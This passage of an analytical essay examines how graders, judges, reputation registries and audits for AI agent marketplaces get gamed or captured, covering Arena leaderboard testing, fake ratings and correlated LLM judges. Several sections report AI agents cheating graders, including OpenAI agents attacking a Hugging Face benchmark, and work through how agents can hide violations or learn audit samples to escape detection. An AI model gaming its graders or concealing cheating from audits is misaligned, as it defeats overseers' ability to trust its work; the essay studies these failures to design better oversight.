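The advantage from luck is therefore fairly small and temporary. A company gains a more lasting advantage if its versions really differ and it can find the one voters like best. Meta's Llama 4 entry was a version customised for human preference. Arena said Meta should have made this clearer, in a statement quoted by Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI. Arena considers private testing useful because it helps companies find their best models, which is true to the extent that votes reflect quality.

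Companies also receive users' requests, which they can train on. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of all the data and Google 19.2%, while 29.7% was split among 83 models with downloadable weights. When the researchers raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mixture from 0% to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from similar requests, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Gains on other tasks were limited. Arena points out that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 questions with an LLM judge and no human votes, so the experiment doesn't show how much the data would improve a model's position on the leaderboard.

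Private testing is a way of gaming the oracle under its existing rules if every company can test 27 versions. It becomes capture if the operator offers it only to favoured companies, because those companies have then changed the rules. Singh and colleagues describe an unstated policy that benefited a few providers. Arena says that its policy has been public since March 2024, that any provider can submit as many versions as capacity allows, and that it tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in early 2025. The study discloses that several of its authors work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. Even a rule that is open to all favours large companies, because they have more versions to test.

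Arena has since changed its rules several times. LMArena's *Leaderboard Policy* of May 2025 stated that all providers may test several versions. If a developer had tested more than ten models in parallel, the policy introduced a "provisional" mark that stayed on its model until 2,000 new votes came in. It also promised a public list of retired models. Singh and colleagues had counted 205 models that Arena had quietly stopped showing to users, against 47 on the official list. In September 2025, according to LMArena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, Arena added a "preliminary" mark for every model that had first appeared anonymously. The rules of April 2026, in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, require a company that offers a model on Arena before its general release to confirm in writing that the released version will be identical.

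Those rules don't ban withdrawing scores or set a fixed limit on private versions, such as three at a time, though both were among the main demands in the study. Companies can still test several versions and receive the results privately. Willison complained that Arena's first replies didn't address the problem of picking the best score and hiding the rest. Readers can see from the new marks that a score may fall, but not how many versions the company tried. Publishing that number would expose most of the remaining problem.

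### Evidence that belongs to the company

An evaluator can refuse payment and still depend on the company it evaluates, because the company holds the evidence. Wijk and colleagues took no fee for investigating how OpenAI's agents came to attack Hugging Face, but they accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000, to analyse the transcripts. OpenAI had the right to redact the report and set the dates that the investigation covered. It also limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to thirty, while the private version had more than a hundred. The investigators changed the draft's structure, emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments.

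The investigators disclose in a footnote to their report that METR depends on good working relationships with AI companies. They also knew that the report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders to examine serious incidents in future. They write that these considerations affected "judgment calls" in drafting, editing and agreeing on redactions, but that they stand by their substantive claims and conclusions.

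They defend the arrangement by saying it produced evidence that outsiders would not otherwise have had. OpenAI let them in while it was still investigating, gave them unredacted transcripts, and invited them back twice after they raised questions about gaps in the data. They think this sets a good precedent and don't want to punish a company for being open.

Critics replied that OpenAI got the credit for an independent investigation without submitting to one. They objected to the short period covered and to the fixed list of questions, which left out whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern. The investigators also could not run the main model involved. The critics' main objection was that investigators cannot be fully independent if they need OpenAI's goodwill to get their next investigation. Some want laws that would give outside investigators access after serious incidents, as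 accident investigators have in aviation. Several of the critics praised the investigators' work and criticised OpenAI's terms instead.

The footnote makes this dependence unusually visible, so readers are less likely to mistake the report for an unrestricted inquiry. But it doesn't show which sentences would have been different without that dependence. The investigators say they noted every important redaction, but this covers deleted facts and not softer wording, which would show in the earlier drafts. A regulator that chose the investigators and guaranteed their access would remove much of the pressure, as random assignment did in Gujarat.

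Outside auditing of AI companies is about to become more common. On 3 December 2026, the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December (Reuters, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, December 2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. If each company chooses and pays its own auditor, as the word "hire" suggests, the arrangement will share the main weakness of Gujarat's old system.

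### Supplying the ratings

When a score is an average of ratings, a party can capture it by writing the ratings. This is easy to study in the public registry under the *ERC-8004* standard, because every rating is on a blockchain. Xiong and colleagues found that almost none of the records, or the files attached to them, pointed to a payment or to a task that the agent had performed. They also looked for reviewers who might belong to the same campaign by tracing which account had first sent each reviewer money.

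| Blockchain | Ratings with no sign of a payment or task | Reviewers flagged as possible Sybils | Rated agents with no ratings left after removing flagged ones | Median cost of posting a rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethereum | 98.7% | 73.5% | 15.8% | $0.055 |
| BNB Smart Chain | 100.0% | 59.2% | 77.9% | $0.0042 |
| Base | 99.3% | 90.6% | 86.8% | $0.0027 |

A missing reference doesn't prove that a rating is fake, since the standard makes this evidence optional. Xiong and colleagues therefore also checked whether each reviewer on Base had ever made the type of payment that agents there commonly accept, and found that only 6.2% had.

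The registry's one rule against self-promotion is that an agent's owner or authorised operator cannot rate the agent. The rule applies to accounts rather than people, so an owner can still rate the agent from a second account.

Very few ratings are enough to change a score. The registry's built-in summary is a plain average, and it accepts almost any number as a rating. If an agent has *n* ratings with an average of *m*, a single new rating of

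*v* = (*n* + 1)*τ* − *nm*

moves the average to any target *τ*. The agent with the most ratings had 1,552 of them, averaging 99.9. One rating of about −155,000 would bring it down to zero.

Restricting ratings to the range from 0 to 100 prevents this trick but not the attack. To raise an average from *m* to *τ*, an owner then needs

*k* = *n*(*τ* − *m*) / (100 − *τ*)

ratings of 100, rounded up. An agent with four ratings that average 80 needs four more to reach 90. On each of the three blockchains, the median agent needed just one rating to get to 90. On Base that costs about a quarter of a cent, while the median agent there had received $0.70 in payments, some 259 times as much.

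An agent's owner gains from inflating its score, and a competitor from ruining it. The signs of manipulation are accounts funded from the same source, repeated scores and labels, and many ratings from a few accounts. On BNB Smart Chain, 76 reviewers wrote all 29,444 ratings. A large number of ratings is weak evidence of use. In a separate count, *The Web4 Agent Economy* (2026) found that Base had 10.5% of registered agents but 79.5% of the feedback.

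These traces suggest coordination, but not always an attempt to promote an agent. Unrelated people can receive their first funds from the same exchange, so a shared source doesn't prove a shared owner. Among agents that also had unflagged ratings, the flagged ratings raised the median agent's score by 11 points on Ethereum but lowered it by 9.1 on BNB Smart Chain. Some of the records may come from automated services that score every agent they find. Others are not ratings, because the same field can hold an agent's revenue in dollars. Whatever the cause, a buyer can learn little from the average about whether an agent does good work.

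An owner who can build a reputation cheaply can also afford to lose it. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models an agent that can cheat once, abandon its identity and start again. The agent stays honest only if the future business it would lose, plus the cost of recovering, exceeds what it can take now. A good record attracts larger jobs, which raises both what the agent would lose by cheating and what it could take. If a new account and a few dozen ratings cost almost nothing, reputation may not deter cheating at all.

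Xiong and colleagues recommend requiring each rating to be linked to a real payment or task, using the median rating instead of the average, and limiting the influence of accounts funded from the same source. Proof of payment isn't enough, because an owner can pay its own agent from another account and lose only the transaction fee. A rating would have to cost more the more influence it has.

*AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) limits the damage fake accounts can do instead of identifying them. Each agent sets a limit on how much money it will trust another with, and a payment goes through only if a chain of these limits connects the buyer to the seller. If honest agents have extended trust to a dishonest group through two links of $10 each, they can have at most $20 at risk in total, however many accounts the group controls, because trust among the fake accounts doesn't enlarge those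 two links. In tests with up to 10,000 fake identities, losses stayed within the limit, and approving an ordinary payment cost between $0.04 and $0.21. That is little for a $500 job but far too much for an answer that costs a tenth of a cent. The design also assumes that the agents from which trust first spreads are honest, so an interested party that got to choose them would have captured the system.

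### A judge from the same family

Many agents and many LLM judges run on models from the same few developers. If a judge favours its own model's work, agents built on that model have an advantage even if their owners do nothing to get it. This advantage becomes a route to capture when an agent's owner or a model's developer can influence the choice of judge.

This bias is hard to measure because a judge that prefers its own answers may be right. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) compares a judge's scores for its own answers with trusted reference scores for the same answers, and counts only the difference as bias.

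*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) applies a similar idea to medical questions, comparing each judge's ranking of its own answer with outside judges' rankings of the same answer. Every judge ranked its own answer higher than the outside judges did. This was true even of Qwen, whose answers came first in fewer than 1% of judgments. Hiding the models' names removed only about 8% of the bias, which suggests that judges respond to something in the answers themselves, such as a familiar style.

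The evidence that judges also favour other models from their own family is weaker. In the medical study, judges ranked their family's answers higher by about as much as their own, but the family figure includes each judge's rankings of its own answers. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026), which tested judges that handle images as well as text, found that every model favoured itself. Among models based on Qwen, one model favoured another in 9 of 12 pairings. If each pairing were a coin toss, 9 or more would come up about 7% of the time, so this is suggestive at best. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) uses a cleaner design in which no judge scores its own output, so any preference must come from the family or something related to it.

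*CAREBench* (2026), a test of how safely models respond to risks involving children, looked for the same bias and found no strong pattern except when Gemini 3.1 Pro was the only judge. Gemini 3.1 Pro was also the least stable judge and agreed least with people. The size of the bias therefore seems to depend on the judge and the task, and a figure from medicine may not apply to invoice programs.

Even a moderate bias can change who wins a contest. In the earlier model with 100 agents and normal errors, suppose half of the agents share the judge's family, and the judge adds half a standard deviation of true quality to their scores. Although the two groups are equally good, the winner comes from the favoured group about seven times in ten. The bias appears as a gap between the judge's ranking and an outside panel's ranking of the same work, which the operator can see only by paying for that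 panel. The marketplace should at least record which model each agent and each judge runs on, because nobody can look for the gap later without that record.

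## One oracle or several

When payments, rankings, reputation records and training all depend on one oracle, a wrong verdict affects all of them. A buyer who compares agent 37's score, ranking and record will find that they agree, but only because all three come from the same verdict.

### What one failure costs

Suppose 20 marketplaces each grade 50 jobs a month, and any oracle has a 10% chance of containing an exploit that earns full marks for worthless work. If all 20 share one oracle, there is a 10% chance that all 1,000 jobs are exposed, so the expected number of exposed jobs is 100. If each marketplace has its own, independently built oracle, the expected number is the same, but the chance that more than half of the marketplaces are exposed is less than one in a million.

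Sharing an oracle also makes exploits more valuable. At $500 a job, an exploit that works in one marketplace gives access to $25,000 of work a month, and one that works in all 20 gives access to $500,000, so an agent's owner can afford to spend far more on finding it. But a shared oracle needs repairing only once and its operator can spend more on testing, so if it is well tested, it may be safer than 20 neglected ones.

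Spreading jobs over many oracles limits the damage from any one fault, but each job still depends on a single verdict. Alternatively, several graders can score the same job.

### The arithmetic of a majority

Take three graders who are each right 80% of the time and whose errors are independent. The majority is right if all three are right or exactly two are:

0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.512 + 0.384 = 0.896.

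Five such graders reach 94.2%, and nine reach 98.0%. The French mathematician Condorcet described this effect in 1785. A majority can also be less accurate than its members. If three graders are each right 40% of the time, their majority is right 35.2% of the time.

Graders who share training data, evidence or habits tend to fail on the same work. Let *r* be the correlation between any two graders' errors. If each grader's score has an error variance of σ², the average of *n* scores has a variance of

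σ² × (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) / *n*.

The average of *m* independent scores has a variance of σ²/*m*. Setting the two equal shows that *n* correlated graders carry about as much information as

*m* = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

independent ones. At *r* = 0.5, nine graders are worth 9/5 = 1.8, and no number of them would be worth more than 2.

The formula is exact for averages but only a rough guide to majority votes. If three graders are each right 80% of the time, with a correlation of 0.5 between every pair, their majority can be right anywhere from 72% to 88% of the time. It reaches 88% when graders fail either alone or all together, because the other two outvote every lone error. It falls to 72%, below the accuracy of each grader, when nobody ever fails alone, because the majority is then wrong whenever anyone is.

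Josef Chen (2026) proves in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* that correlations between pairs of models don't determine how often all the models fail together. If all the models are wrong together on a share *β* of the questions, no vote or other way of choosing among their answers can be right more than 1 − *β* of the time. On a set of mathematics problems, all 67 models in the study failed together on 5.2%, while a standard calculation from the pairwise correlations predicted 2.1%. The 5.2% figure is imprecise because it is based on only 17 problems.

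### How correlated language models are

Several recent studies have found that judges' errors are correlated enough to cancel most of the benefit of a panel. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven developers do tasks such as judging whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The majority view of 100 people counted as the right answer. On the main set of 1,000 items, the judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the nine judges worth 2.18 independent ones. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time. Kohli estimated that it would have been right about 94% of the time if the judges had kept their individual error patterns but erred independently.

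Judges in *RewardBench* pick the better of two answers, which is closer to grading agents' work, and there the nine judges were equivalent to 1.99 independent ones. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found a similar problem with 15 models that answered legal questions. When several models got a question wrong, on average 87% of them chose the same wrong answer.

| Test | Models | Majority vote | Best single model |
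|---|---|---|---|
| Relations between sentences, main set | 9 | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| Relations between sentences, second set | 9 | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| Choosing the likelier explanation | 9 | 88.7% | 91.2% |
| *RewardBench* | 9 | 92.7% | 95.5% |
| Colombian law | 15 | 84.3% | 90.5% |

The last column makes single models look better than they would in practice, because an operator needs known answers to find out which model is best. On Kohli's main set, the panel was 4.5 points better than a judge picked at random, since the average judge was right 67.5% of the time. A panel is therefore a reasonable precaution when an operator can't tell good judges from bad ones, though the best judge alone will often do as well if the operator can test them.

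Unanimity is also weaker evidence than it looks. All nine judges agreed on 319 items and were wrong on 9.1% of them, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the correlation between their errors to 0.46. More sophisticated ways of weighting the votes hardly helped.

People seem to make more varied mistakes than models do. Kohli estimated that ten human labels were worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent ones, depending on the test. In forecasting, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average error correlation of 0.77 among three models and cited a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for people.

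Using judges from different companies reduces the correlation between them less than one might hope. In Kohli's study, the three most correlated pairs all came from different companies, and the most correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models have more correlated errors, so the problem may not go away as models improve.

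Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, explain why variety helps so little. If two graders accept false claims at rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, and their errors have correlation *r*, both accept the same false claim at a rate of

*p*₁*p*₂ + *r*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

Suppose the importer's marketplace pays for a program only if two graders both pass it, and each grader passes 20% of bad programs. If their errors are independent, 4% of bad programs get through, but if the errors have a correlation of 0.5, 12% do. Lowering either grader's error rate reduces both the original 4% and the extra 8% caused by correlation, while using more varied graders reduces only the extra 8%.

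In the experiments, 15 models judged claims, and their verdicts were read from their internal activity as well as their written answers. In one version based on internal activity, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26. The rate at which both models accepted the same false claim fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and in another version it rose slightly. This rate ranged from 0.5% to 29% across individual pairs, so an operator should measure the pair it plans to use.

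Gorbett and colleagues also describe a check that works without known answers. The operator asks both graders about a claim and its opposite, such as "61 is larger than 72" and "61 is smaller than 72". If both graders accept both claims, they share an error. If both accept only the false claim, the check misses their shared error.

### Three models and 1,189 prediction markets

A prediction market lets people bet on events, such as whether a law will pass, and it needs an oracle to declare the outcome. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (Kota, May 2026) tested whether three models do this better than one. It used 1,189 questions that staff at Kalshi, a US exchange, had already settled. The models were DeepSeek-V3, Llama 3.3 70B and a small OpenAI model, named as GPT-5 Nano in the text and GPT-4o in the tables. All three received the same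 web sources for each question.

| Method | Correct |
|---|---|
| Llama alone | 81.24% |
| OpenAI model alone | 82.34% |
| DeepSeek alone | 82.42% |
| Majority vote | 82.93% |
| Vote weighted by the models' stated confidence | 83.43% |
| Vote after discussion | 76.11% |

Weighted voting beat the best single model by 1.01 points, or 12 questions. Kota calls this gain statistically significant but reports no test of it. Independent models of this quality would have reached about 91% by majority vote. These models' errors had correlations of 0.53 to 0.69, so by the formula the three models were equivalent to about 1.4 independent graders.

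In the discussion version, each model answered, read the other two models' reasoning, and could then change its answer. Kota attributes the seven-point drop to confident but wrong models persuading the others, but the study's counts don't support this. Models changed their answers only 88 times, 45 from right to wrong and 43 from wrong to right, for a net loss of two correct answers. The discussion version was also worse before any discussion. When all three models agreed in its first round, they were right 80.2% of the time, compared with 88.3% in the independent version. Something else probably differed between the two runs, so the result is weak evidence against discussion.

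Of the 1,170 questions that Kota compared across both versions, 164 (14%) were answered wrong in both. One was whether the actor Glen Powell would host *Saturday Night Live* that season. He did, but none of the ten sources mentioned it, and all three models answered no. A fourth model with the same sources would probably have answered no too. Adding judges in the importer's marketplace doesn't help either if every sample invoice is in euros.

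The votes were more useful for deciding which questions a person should settle:

| Agreement and average confidence | Questions | Majority correct |
|---|---|---|
| All agree, high confidence | 563 | 97.87% |
| All agree, lower confidence | 415 | 75.42% |
| Two against one | 211 | 57.82% |

Kota proposes accepting only the answers in the top row automatically, which covers 47.4% of the questions, and sending the rest to people. An operator with less money for human review could accept every unanimous answer, which would cover 82.3% of the questions, but only 88.34% of those answers would be right. Checking only the answers on which the models disagreed would miss 114 of the majority's 203 errors, because those were unanimous. Kota set the threshold for high confidence at the median for these same questions, so the rule needs testing on new ones. Kota also suggests letting models answer that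 the evidence is insufficient, which might have caught cases like Powell's.

### Paying graders when nobody knows the answer

Graders need a reason to work carefully. The marketplace can't simply pay them for correct verdicts, because if it knew the correct verdicts it wouldn't need graders. It can pay them for agreeing with each other, but they may then agree on a wrong verdict.

Suppose two graders assess invoice programs, half of which have a hidden bug in how they handle credit notes. Testing a program on credit notes costs a grader $4 and always reveals any such bug. A grader can instead skim the instructions for free and pass every program. The marketplace pays each grader $10 whenever their verdicts match. The table shows what a grader earns per program on average.

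| This grader | The other grader checks | The other grader skims |
|---|---|---|
| Checks and reports honestly | $6 | $1 |
| Skims and passes everything | $5 | $10 |

If both graders check, neither gains by switching to skimming. But if both skim, they earn $10 each instead of $6 and pass every faulty program. A grader who reports the bug in agent 37's program while the other skims loses $4, when both could have earned $10 by agreeing that the program works. The graders don't need to conspire, because each will skim if they expect the other to.

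*Peer prediction* is a family of payment rules that use graders' reports to check each other while trying to avoid this problem. One version subtracts the agreement that would occur anyway. The marketplace could pay

$20 × (agreement on the same program − agreement on different programs),

where agreement is 1 if the verdicts match and 0 if they don't. Two graders who pass everything agree on different programs as often as on the same one, so they earn nothing. Two honest graders always agree on the same program but agree only half the time on different ones. They earn $10 on average, or $6 after the cost of checking.

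This rule fails when graders rely on the same irrelevant cue. Suppose half the programs have tidy instructions, and tidiness has nothing to do with the bug. If both graders pass the tidy programs and fail the others, their verdicts match just as honest verdicts would. The graders earn the same $10 and save the $4. Language models that like the same writing style could do this without intending to cheat.

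Jiang, Feng and Mehta (2026), in *Incentive-Aligned Multi-Source LLM Summaries*, use a peer-prediction rule to decide which sources a search system should trust. The system splits a draft answer into claims, checks whether each source supports each claim, and drops sources whose agreement with the others carries little information. This improved factual accuracy in their experiments. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) proves that answering honestly is approximately the best strategy in its scheme, even when graders start with different beliefs. The proof requires a large pool of participants and graders, with beliefs drawn independently from the same distribution, and a panel of three similar models is far from meeting those conditions.

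*Staking* adds a penalty, since each grader puts down a deposit and loses it after a wrong verdict. Its value depends on who decides that a verdict was wrong. In Kleros, a system for settling disputes on a blockchain, the other jurors decide. As *Accord* (2026) describes it, Kleros draws jurors at random, with better odds for those who have staked more. Jurors who vote with the majority receive fees and the deposits of those who don't. Each appeal doubles the panel and adds one, so a panel of 3 grows to 7 and then 15, which makes bribing a majority more expensive.

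Such deposits can make the herding worse. If the example had a third grader and anyone in the minority forfeited a $20 deposit to the majority, the one grader who reported the bug would lose $24 instead of $4. *Accord* proposes a similar jury system for another blockchain, Solana. Stakes would affect only a juror's chance of selection, and all selected jurors would have an equal vote.

Deposits work better when a more reliable check decides who loses them. In *A Protocol for Trustless Verification Under Uncertainty* (2025), the agent that does the work, anyone who challenges it and the verifier all post deposits. A verifier whose verdict is found wrong on escalation pays a penalty. The deposits also have to be at least as large as the gain from cheating. If two of three graders could split $500 by passing a bad program, each would need at least $250 at stake, even if the later check always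 caught them.

### Quality Markets

*The Oracle Problem in Autonomous Agent Commerce* proposes combining competition with stakes. Simple programs first check whatever is unambiguous, such as whether a file has the agreed format. Questions of judgment then go to a "Quality Market", where competing verification agents stake their reputations on their verdicts. The proposal comes from René Dechamps Otamendi, who built the agent marketplace BotNode.

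The second half, Quality Markets, is "Not built yet", according to Dechamps in *Your Agent Hired Another Agent. The Output Was Garbage. The Money's Gone*. BotNode currently releases payment if the output matches a format that both sides agreed on in advance, and refunds the buyer if it doesn't. A mistranslation in the agreed format would therefore pass.

Dechamps bases the case for a market on theorems by Gödel, Tarski and Rice, which limit what a general procedure can prove or decide. These theorems rule out a perfect checker for every possible program, but not a good test of whether an invoice program handles credit notes. The same limits apply to a market, because its verifiers also have to judge the work.

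The harder problem is deciding which verifiers deserve their reputations. If verifiers gain reputation by agreeing with each other, the market has the same weakness as the payment rules above. If reputation depends on buyers' complaints, verifiers will do well by missing flaws that buyers can't see. If the agents being graded choose the verifier, lenient verifiers will win business, as they did in Gujarat. *Who Judges the Machine?* (Dechamps Otamendi, 2026) also discusses a verifier that plans to cheat once and leave. Reputation does little to deter verifiers or agents that can easily create new identities.

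### A vote on a deal that had not happened

Polymarket, a blockchain-based prediction market, relies on a staking system called UMA. Anyone can propose an outcome by posting a bond, and the proposal stands if nobody challenges it. If someone does, people who have staked UMA's tokens vote, and those with larger stakes get more votes.

In March 2025, people had traded about $7 million in a market on whether Ukraine would agree to a mineral deal with the United States before April. *Polymarket, UMA Communities Lock Horns After $7M Ukraine Bet Resolves* (Malwa, 2025) reports that the market's probability of "yes" jumped from 9% to 100% between 24 and 25 March, although the two countries had reached no official agreement. Somebody had proposed "yes" with a $750 bond and others had challenged it, but the token vote confirmed it.

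Suspicion fell on an account called BornTooLate.eth, which held about 1.3 million UMA tokens and had voted "yes". According to *Accord*, one actor held about 25% of the voting power and changed the outcome. A quarter isn't a majority, so other holders must have voted the same way or abstained. *SoK* (2025), a survey of decentralised prediction markets, explains that UMA's voters do better by matching the majority, so an honest voter may be afraid to oppose a large holder. When the survey appeared, the top five accounts controlled 45.6% of the votes.

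UMA's supporters denied that this was an attack and said the oracle had worked as intended, according to *A Contentious Ukraine Bet Leads to Clash Between Polymarket, UMA Communities* (2025). Polymarket said the mineral market had resolved against its own clarification of the rules, but it refused refunds because it did not consider this a "market failure". In a later dispute over whether Ukraine's president had worn a suit, UMA's co-founder, Hart Lambur, rejected claims of manipulation.

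The motive is unclear. The largest winner made about $55,000, while the account's tokens would have cost over $2 million. But voting didn't use up the tokens, so the account's owner could use them again or sell them. Under UMA's rules the winning vote defines the correct outcome, so the winning voters' deposits were safe even though the deal didn't exist.

*The Oracle Is Not Enough* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) identifies this lack of an independent check as the main weakness of final votes. In its design, token holders still vote first, but anyone who posts a bond can appeal to a trusted reviewer, who can take the deposits of those who voted wrongly and use them to compensate traders. A market goes to a vote only if buying the result would put at least as much stake at risk as an attacker could gain. The design also pays voters enough to cover the cost of checking the facts. In simulations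 with Polymarket data and mid-range costs, this pay came to at most about $120 for 99% of qualifying markets. That is affordable for a market worth millions, but it is almost a quarter of the importer's $500.

A language model might replace the voters. Wen, Zhou and Huang (2026) found in *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* that the best of five models matched UMA's final ruling in 232 of 259 disputed markets (89.6%). Matching UMA is a doubtful measure of accuracy, since a model that correctly answered "no" on the mineral deal would have been marked wrong.

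Polymarket later introduced a managed version of the oracle. *Resolution Is Not Settlement, Part I* (2026) reports that one account made 66% of its 13,707 proposals in September 2025, so an oracle that is formally open to anyone can still depend heavily on one participant. The paper also reports that the first proposal matched the final outcome 99.8% of the time. That figure may reflect good proposals, but an unchallenged proposal becomes the final outcome whether or not it is right.

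### Choosing between a grader, a panel and a market

| | One accountable grader | Panel | Open market |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | One grading per job | One grading per member, plus human review of doubtful cases | Fees that cover careful checking, plus deposits and appeals |
| Main benefit | Buyers know who is responsible, and one repair fixes every job | Varied errors partly cancel, and disagreement flags doubtful work | Specialists can compete to judge unusual work |
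| Main weakness | One fault or bribe affects every job | Shared blind spots look like certainty | Graders may follow the expected verdict, and rich ones can buy influence |
| Correcting a wrong verdict | The grader or its operator | A person outside the panel | An appeal body, if the market has one |

A panel or a market still needs a way to make the final decision in a dispute. If a trusted reviewer decides, the system still relies on a single accountable grader for the hardest cases. If another vote decides, a sufficiently powerful group can win every appeal. Using the trusted grader only for appeals makes its work affordable and reduces the number of verdicts that someone could change by bribing it.

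The choice should also depend on how much harm a mistake could do. De Rossi and colleagues' standard for agents calls for lighter checks on ordering a pizza than on a medical diagnosis. A one-cent translation is too cheap to justify paying a jury, so it may get only a format check and a cheap judge.

For the $500 invoice job, several judges reading the same code would add little. Graders that use different evidence are more likely to make different mistakes. The marketplace could run every program on hidden invoices, have one well-tested judge assess the instructions for staff, and pay a programmer to examine the three finalists. The programmer would cost $90, at half an hour per finalist and $60 an hour.

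## Audits and penalties

Paying a programmer $90 to examine three finalists makes sense for a $500 job. A marketplace that handles thousands of small jobs can afford such a careful check on only a few, but it needs agents to behave on the rest too. If agents don't know which jobs the marketplace will audit, the threat of a penalty can influence their work on every job.

### How large the penalty must be

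The economist Gary Becker set out the basic condition in 1968. Cheating doesn't pay if

gain < chance of detection × penalty.

A heavier penalty can therefore make up for fewer audits. But an audit detects cheating only if the evidence still exists, so the condition needs another factor:

gain < share of work audited × chance that the evidence survives × penalty.

Suppose an agent saves $100 by faking its tests on credit notes, and the marketplace audits 5% of jobs.

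| Chance that the evidence survives | The penalty must exceed |
|---|---|
| 100% | $2,000 |
| 20% | $10,000 |
| 0% | No penalty is large enough |

Many people could not pay $10,000, which limits how far fines can replace inspections. *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?* (Gans and Holden, 2026) points out that this limit doesn't apply to a developer training an agent, because the developer writes the agent's objective and decides how heavily it penalizes violations. A marketplace has less power because it doesn't train the agents and can take from their owners only the money it holds or can recover.

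### Why more audits can lead to more hiding

In Gans and Holden's model, an agent that breaks the rules also decides how much effort to put into hiding the violation, for example by rewriting its command history. They prove that stronger auditing deters some violations but makes the agents that still cheat put more effort into hiding them.

For example, suppose cheating still gains the agent $100 and the penalty is $1,000. The agent can spend $30 to hide its cheating so well that an audit finds it only one time in five.

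| Share audited | Expected profit, open cheating | Expected profit, hidden cheating | Best choice for the agent | Chance of catching it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | $70 | $64 | Cheat openly | 3% |
| 5% | $50 | $60 | Cheat and hide it | 1% |
| 10% | $0 | $50 | Cheat and hide it | 2% |
| 36% | −$260 | −$2 | Work honestly | – |

When the operator raises the audit rate from 3% to 5%, this agent starts hiding its cheating, and the chance of catching it falls from 3% to 1%. An operator who counted only the agents it caught would think cheating had fallen by two thirds. If the agent could not hide its cheating, auditing just over 10% of jobs would be enough to deter it. Because it can, the operator has to audit more than 35% of jobs, or audit 10% and raise the penalty above $3,500.

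Hiding violations can also harm people outside the market. Gans and Holden show that more auditing can increase the harm a persistent violator does to others. This might happen if an agent breaks into other computers to hide what it did.

### When rare audits are enough

According to Gans and Holden, rare random audits can deter every type of agent in their model if three conditions hold:

- The evidence of a violation survives attempts to conceal it. If an agent can erase all of it for less than the violation gains, no penalty and no audit rate will deter every agent.
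- The agent can't find out before it acts whether an audit will follow.
- The penalty can be larger than the loss of the reward for the task.

Keeping the audit sample secret matters because an agent that knows the sample can cheat safely on every other job. If an agent can find out for $20 whether a job is in the 5% sample, it can cheat on the other 95% and net an average of $75 per job. A larger penalty wouldn't deter it because it is never caught, and the operator would have to audit at least 80% of jobs to make the spying unprofitable. Systems that combine rare audits with severe penalties are the most vulnerable. An operator can avoid the problem by waiting until the work has arrived and then choosing the sample in a way agents can't predict.

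An operator can also choose the grader at random. Suppose honest work scores 60 with every grader, while an exploit scores 100 with most graders and 0 with one that would expose it. If the operator picks that grader 30% of the time, the exploit averages 70 and still beats honest work. A developer could train the agent to avoid uncertain scores, so that it prefers a certain 60 to an uncertain average of 70. In Gans and Holden's model, this can work only if the exploit's score with the grader that exposes it, minus what the agent loses by hiding it, is lower than the score for honest work. An agent that still uses the exploit may also hide it more.

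### Jobs that nobody can do

The threat of losing a reward does not deter an agent that could not have earned it honestly. In the earlier example of a damaged invoice file, if the auditor catches 90% of inventions, an agent that invents the entries still has a 10% chance of receiving $500. Its expected payment is $50, while an agent that stops gets nothing. With 99% detection, the expected payment from inventing the entries is still $5. Gans and Holden prove that if stopping earns nothing and the only penalty for being caught is losing the reward, an attempt to cheat that costs nothing is never worse for the agent than stopping, and it is better unless detection is certain.

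DeepMind warned its mathematics agents in their instructions that it would detect any attempt to bypass verification and reject the submission "with zero credit", according to the newsletter Import AI (2026). Some of the agents cheated anyway. The threat gives an agent that can't solve a problem little reason not to cheat, because it would expect zero credit either way.

Gans and Holden explain the attack on Hugging Face in a similar way. *Fixed or just hidden?* (Hochberg, 2026) reports that OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks, and that these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on their message board. The grader gave credit only for a correct flag, and the worst penalty the agents expected was disqualification, so agents that thought they were already disqualified expected no further penalty. Agents also had a reason to find out how the grader worked,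 because OpenAI had set its rules in advance.

But the evidence of the main violation survived the agents' known attempts to alter it. Gans and Holden therefore attribute the failure to the size of the penalty and the timing of the draw, both of which OpenAI controlled.

One remedy is to credit an agent that stops and reports the problem. In the example with 90% detection, a credit of more than $50 for reporting the damaged file makes honesty the better choice. OpenAI has adopted this idea since the incident. Hochberg reports that OpenAI's new graders also give credit when a model recognises that a task is broken, asks what the task means or stops without doing harm.

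Honesty is harder to encourage after an agent has broken a rule. A small fine for confessing encourages disclosure but also weakens the deterrent against the original violation, and Gans and Holden find that there may be no single fine that achieves both disclosure and deterrence. They suggest a heavy penalty for carrying on after a violation, which works if the agent can't easily continue without leaving evidence. Training may also help. *Training agents to self report misbehavior* found that teaching agents to flag their own misconduct significantly reduced undetected attacks in 15 environments unlike those used in training.

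### How much to pay for stopping

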